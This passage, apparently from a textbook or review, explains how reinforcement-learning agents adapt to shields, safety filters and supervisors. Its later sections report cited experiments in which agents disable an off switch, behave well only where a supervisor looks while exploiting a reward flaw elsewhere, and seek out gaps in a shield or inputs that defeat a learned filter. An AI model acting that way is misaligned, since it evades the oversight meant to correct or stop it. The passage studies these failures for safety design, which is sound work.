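A learner can converge to a poor policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect safety filter does not prevent the learner from matching the long-run return of the best safe policy. A safety filter is the control engineer's counterpart of a post-shield, usually for machines with continuous motion. A perfect filter replaces exactly those actions that could take the agent out of the winning region. The executed policy is therefore always safe, so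 its return cannot exceed that of the best safe policy. The filter never changes the actions of the best safe policy, so the learner can also achieve that return.

The theorem requires the same filter at deployment. A shield computed from a cautious abstraction isn't perfect in this sense. With such a shield, the learner converges to the best policy the shield permits, which may earn less reward than the best safe policy.

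Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car. The first simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car would reach a known safe state, such as a standstill. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The second used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than the methods without a filter. With either filter, the car's final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered learner.

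In one of the tasks, the simulating filter also made learning much faster. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that blocking actions can instead slow learning, because visits to unsafe states can help an agent understand its task. The theorem concerns only the eventual result, so it does not settle whether a filter will speed up or slow down learning.

### Crediting an action that the shield replaced

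Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and its valve is closed. The learner proposes to open the valve, but the shield keeps it closed. The heater uses 5 units of energy in the next second, so the reward is −5. The learner can enter −5 under "keep closed", but it also has to decide what to enter under "open".

One of the two options Alshiekh and colleagues describe is to give the blocked action the same reward as the action that replaced it, so "open" also receives −5. At 95 litres, proposing "open" has the same effect as proposing the safe action, so their values end up equal and the learner has no reason to prefer the safe one. This does no harm while the shield is on, but without it the learner chooses between the two arbitrarily and may flood the tank.

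The other option is to punish the choice by entering a negative number under "open" in place of the reward. The number has to be lower than the −5 the learner gets for keeping the valve closed. With a punishment of −1, for example, the learner would come to prefer "open". Adding the negative number to the reward, instead of replacing the reward with it, avoids this problem.

Even a large punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids all unsafe actions. The learner may have met some situations rarely or never, and a neural network may generalize wrongly to them. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that under both options the shield must stay on after training.

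*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends assigning the reward to the action that the shield executed. If the learner updates only that action's entry, the entry for "open" at 95 litres keeps its initial value forever. If that value is zero and all rewards are negative, "open" remains the highest-valued action, and the learner proposes it every time. A learner that takes the maximum over all actions also overestimates the value of being at 95 litres. Pre-shielding solves this if the learner takes the maximum over permitted actions only.

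Experiments have given conflicting results on whether penalizing a learner for blocked actions helps it. In the 15×9 grid described earlier, only a learner that was not penalized found the best route. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found that a penalty for each intervention improved training on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. They also compared three ways of intervening, which were replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, adjusting it to the closest safe action, and letting the learner choose only from safe actions. All three kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms.

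### Taking the shield away

Some designers would still like to remove the shield after a while. Carr and colleagues consider doing this when the shield is stricter than necessary and a violation is unfortunate but not dangerous. In the test described earlier, they removed the shield either suddenly or gradually, by lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. After training, agents broke the rules 502 times on average if the shield had been removed suddenly and 5 times if it had been removed gradually. Agents that never had a shield broke them 1,023 times, and agents that kept it did not break them at all.

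Removing the shield gradually works because the agent sometimes carries out an action the shield would have blocked and incurs the penalty, while the shield still prevents most of the harm. The 27 violations during training were therefore part of the method. Such violations are acceptable in a simulator but may not be in a chemical plant.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much a controller can come to depend on its filter. A simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so it could not track the path perfectly without leaving that area. The controllers trained with a filter began every episode in a safe state and lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction the filter made. The highest possible return was 250.

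| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With a small penalty, the controllers relied on the filter's corrections so much that they could hardly follow the path without them. A weight of 10 removed this dependence on average, though results varied widely. But all the controllers broke the limits once the filter was off, including those with the largest penalty. So a good return without the filter is no evidence that the controller has learned the filter's rules. (The few violations during filtered training occurred because the researchers had softened the limits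 in the filter to keep its calculations solvable.)

Adding a filter to a drone's controller that has never trained with one also makes the drone jerk back and forth, which engineers call chattering. This happens because the controller keeps choosing actions that would cross a limit and the filter keeps blocking them. On a real drone, training with the filter raised the return by up to 20% compared with training without a filter or penalties.

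More recent work keeps the filter on both during and after training. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots for a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of the field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They trained the filter first, then trained the playing policy with the filter on. In simulation, their robots won more often than robots trained with eight other safe-learning methods. Wu and colleagues note that the playing policy adapts to the filter without an explicit model of it.

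### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a general account of such adaptation. Their modified-action MDP adds one element to an ordinary MDP, the function

$$P_A(a\mid\pi,s),$$

which is the probability that action $a$ reaches the environment in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. Without any interference, this is just $\pi(a\mid s)$. A post-shield moves the probability of each unsafe action to its replacement. The function may depend on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who checks what the learner would do elsewhere before letting it act.

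In this setting, Q-learning records the executed action. Its update uses the reward for that action, the next state and the highest value available there, so it does not involve $P_A$. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values of the unmodified MDP, provided that every action is executed infinitely often in every state. The learner then chooses the action that would be best without interference, even if the interference is constant.

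Sarsa, the relative of Q-learning that appeared in the tank experiment, replaces the highest next value with the value of one particular next action $a'$:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big].$$

When a supervisor can modify actions, there are two ways to choose $a'$, the next action in Sarsa's update. "Virtual Sarsa" draws it from the learner's own policy and, under similar conditions, converges to the same values as Q-learning. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action actually executed next, so it accounts for future interventions. However, it still ignores intervention in the action it is choosing now, and in some environments it has no stable solution.

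Direct reward maximisation does not use these value tables. An evolution strategy, for example, tries whole policies and keeps the variants that earn more reward. Because the interventions affect how much reward a policy earns, this method takes all of them into account.

A drone with two decisions shows the difference. At a junction, it can take a bypass, which earns 6 points and ends the flight, or enter a tunnel, which earns none. In the tunnel, it can fly fast for 10 points, fly slowly for 7 or turn back for 2, and each choice ends the flight. Later points count in full. A supervisor watches 90% of flights and, on those flights, makes the drone turn back whenever it proposes to fly fast. Proposing to fly fast is therefore worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 points on average.

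| Method | At the junction | In the tunnel | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | enter the tunnel | propose to fly fast | 2.8 |
| Empirical Sarsa | take the bypass | would propose to fly fast | 6 |
| Direct reward maximisation | enter the tunnel | fly slowly | 7 |

Q-learning assigns the tunnel a value of 10, the reward for flying fast without interference. Empirical Sarsa assigns it 2.8, because its estimate assumes the agent will propose flying fast and usually be overruled, so the agent chooses the bypass. Only direct maximisation finds the strategy of proposing to fly slowly, which avoids the supervisor's intervention.

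Q-learning would also find the best policy here if it recorded the proposed action instead. The entry for "fast" would then fall to 2.8, below the 7 for "slow". Recording proposals means learning in the product MDP, where the supervisor is part of the environment. So the two convergence results are compatible. Langlois and Everitt note that this is possible only if the intervention depends on what the learner proposes in the current state, and not on its policy in other states.

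The supervisor in this example misses 10% of flights, and the Q-learning theorem depends on such lapses. A strict shield never lets a blocked action run, so the learner cannot find out what the action is worth, and the action's Q-table entry keeps its initial value. The theorem therefore applies better to occasional interruptions than to permanent shields.

### Simulated oversight, off switches and interruptions

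Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in an environment where the agent chooses to do a task in reality or in a simulation, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. It can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 2 points in reality and none in the simulation, while exploiting the flaw earns 3 points in reality and 1 in the simulation. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

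| Method | Choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% of reversed choices. Each method learned a single policy across all 100 training runs. The evolution strategy's policy behaves well where the supervisor looks and exploits the flaw in the reward elsewhere. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because their failures make the flaw obvious.

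Ignoring interventions can also be a disadvantage. In a second environment, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. In a third environment, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions were random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa do not account for changes to their actions, which is why they left the switch alone and also why they drank the whisky. A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by recording the executed action for the switch and the proposed action for the whisky.

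This work builds on *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), in which Orseau and Armstrong studied interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with another. According to Langlois and Everitt, that paper showed that Q-learning and a modified "Safe Sarsa" ignore such interruptions, whereas ordinary Sarsa does not. Langlois and Everitt extend the Q-learning result to interventions that depend on the agent's policy. Both results concern what the agent learns from being interrupted, not whether an interruption will come in time to prevent harm, which is what a shield's proof is about.

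All four methods in these tests are model-free, yet they respond to the same supervisor in three different ways. A designer cannot predict whether an agent will ignore a shield or work around it just by knowing whether the agent has a world model. Value iteration, a standard way to compute a policy from a known model, solves the same equation as Q-learning, so it will also ignore the supervisor if its model describes only what executed actions do.

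Leike and colleagues had earlier proposed that "on-policy" methods, which evaluate the policy they are following, account for interventions, while "off-policy" methods such as Q-learning do not. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but still ignores interventions. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover small tables of values, not neural networks. Langlois and Everitt also say that REINFORCE, which Carr and colleagues used for their main results, behaves differently from all the methods they analysed, but leave open exactly how.

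### Learners and gaps in the shield's model

The safety proof holds for every learner, so as long as its assumptions are true, adaptation cannot cause a violation and affects only the reward and how many times the shield intervenes.

A gap in the model matters more when the reward favours the unsafe actions that the shield allows. In the tank with the wider pipe, the shield wrongly lets the valve open at 91 to 93 litres. Suppose the heater uses the least energy when the tank is nearly full. The learner will then try to keep the level high and open the valve as soon as the level falls to 93 litres, the highest level at which the shield allows it. A learner that acts at random would open the valve there only occasionally, but the reward makes the trained learner do it as often as it can, without any intention to get around the shield.

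How long the learner keeps opening the valve at 93 litres depends on whether the reward includes the harm. If floods reduce the reward, the learner will eventually stop, after some floods. If the reward measures only energy, nothing discourages it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions as an advantage that designers can simplify the reward, because the agent need not learn what the shield already enforces. That is sensible only if they trust the shield's model completely. A penalty for actual violations is never applied when the shield works, and it gives the learner a reason to stop exploiting any gap it finds in the shield.

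Learned filters make this more pressing, because their errors are hard to locate in advance. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy through a learned filter and adds no safety term to the task reward, so that the policy can adapt to interventions without trading safety against performance. The paper acknowledges that its filter only approximates the ideal one and that its safety result therefore does not guarantee that the deployed controller is safe. The method keeps records of earlier unsafe and borderline cases so that the filter does not forget dangerous situations as the policy moves elsewhere. Training need not always lead the learner to a filter's gaps. The neural filter that Oh and colleagues tested made mistakes, but training with it still produced fewer violations than training without a filter. Langlois and Everitt, however, describe experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2017) in which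 a learner found inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

Choosing an algorithm that ignores interventions prevents only some of these problems. A Q-learner that records executed actions gains nothing by disabling an off switch, because it values every action as though nobody would interfere. But when it opens the valve at 93 litres, the shield lets the action through, so the learner records the full reward and returns to the gap like any other learner. It may also keep proposing blocked actions, which will reach the environment if the shield fails. A learner that takes the shield into account can learn to propose fewer blocked actions, but it also has an incentive to seek states where the shield blocks less, including states the shield's model wrongly classifies as safe.
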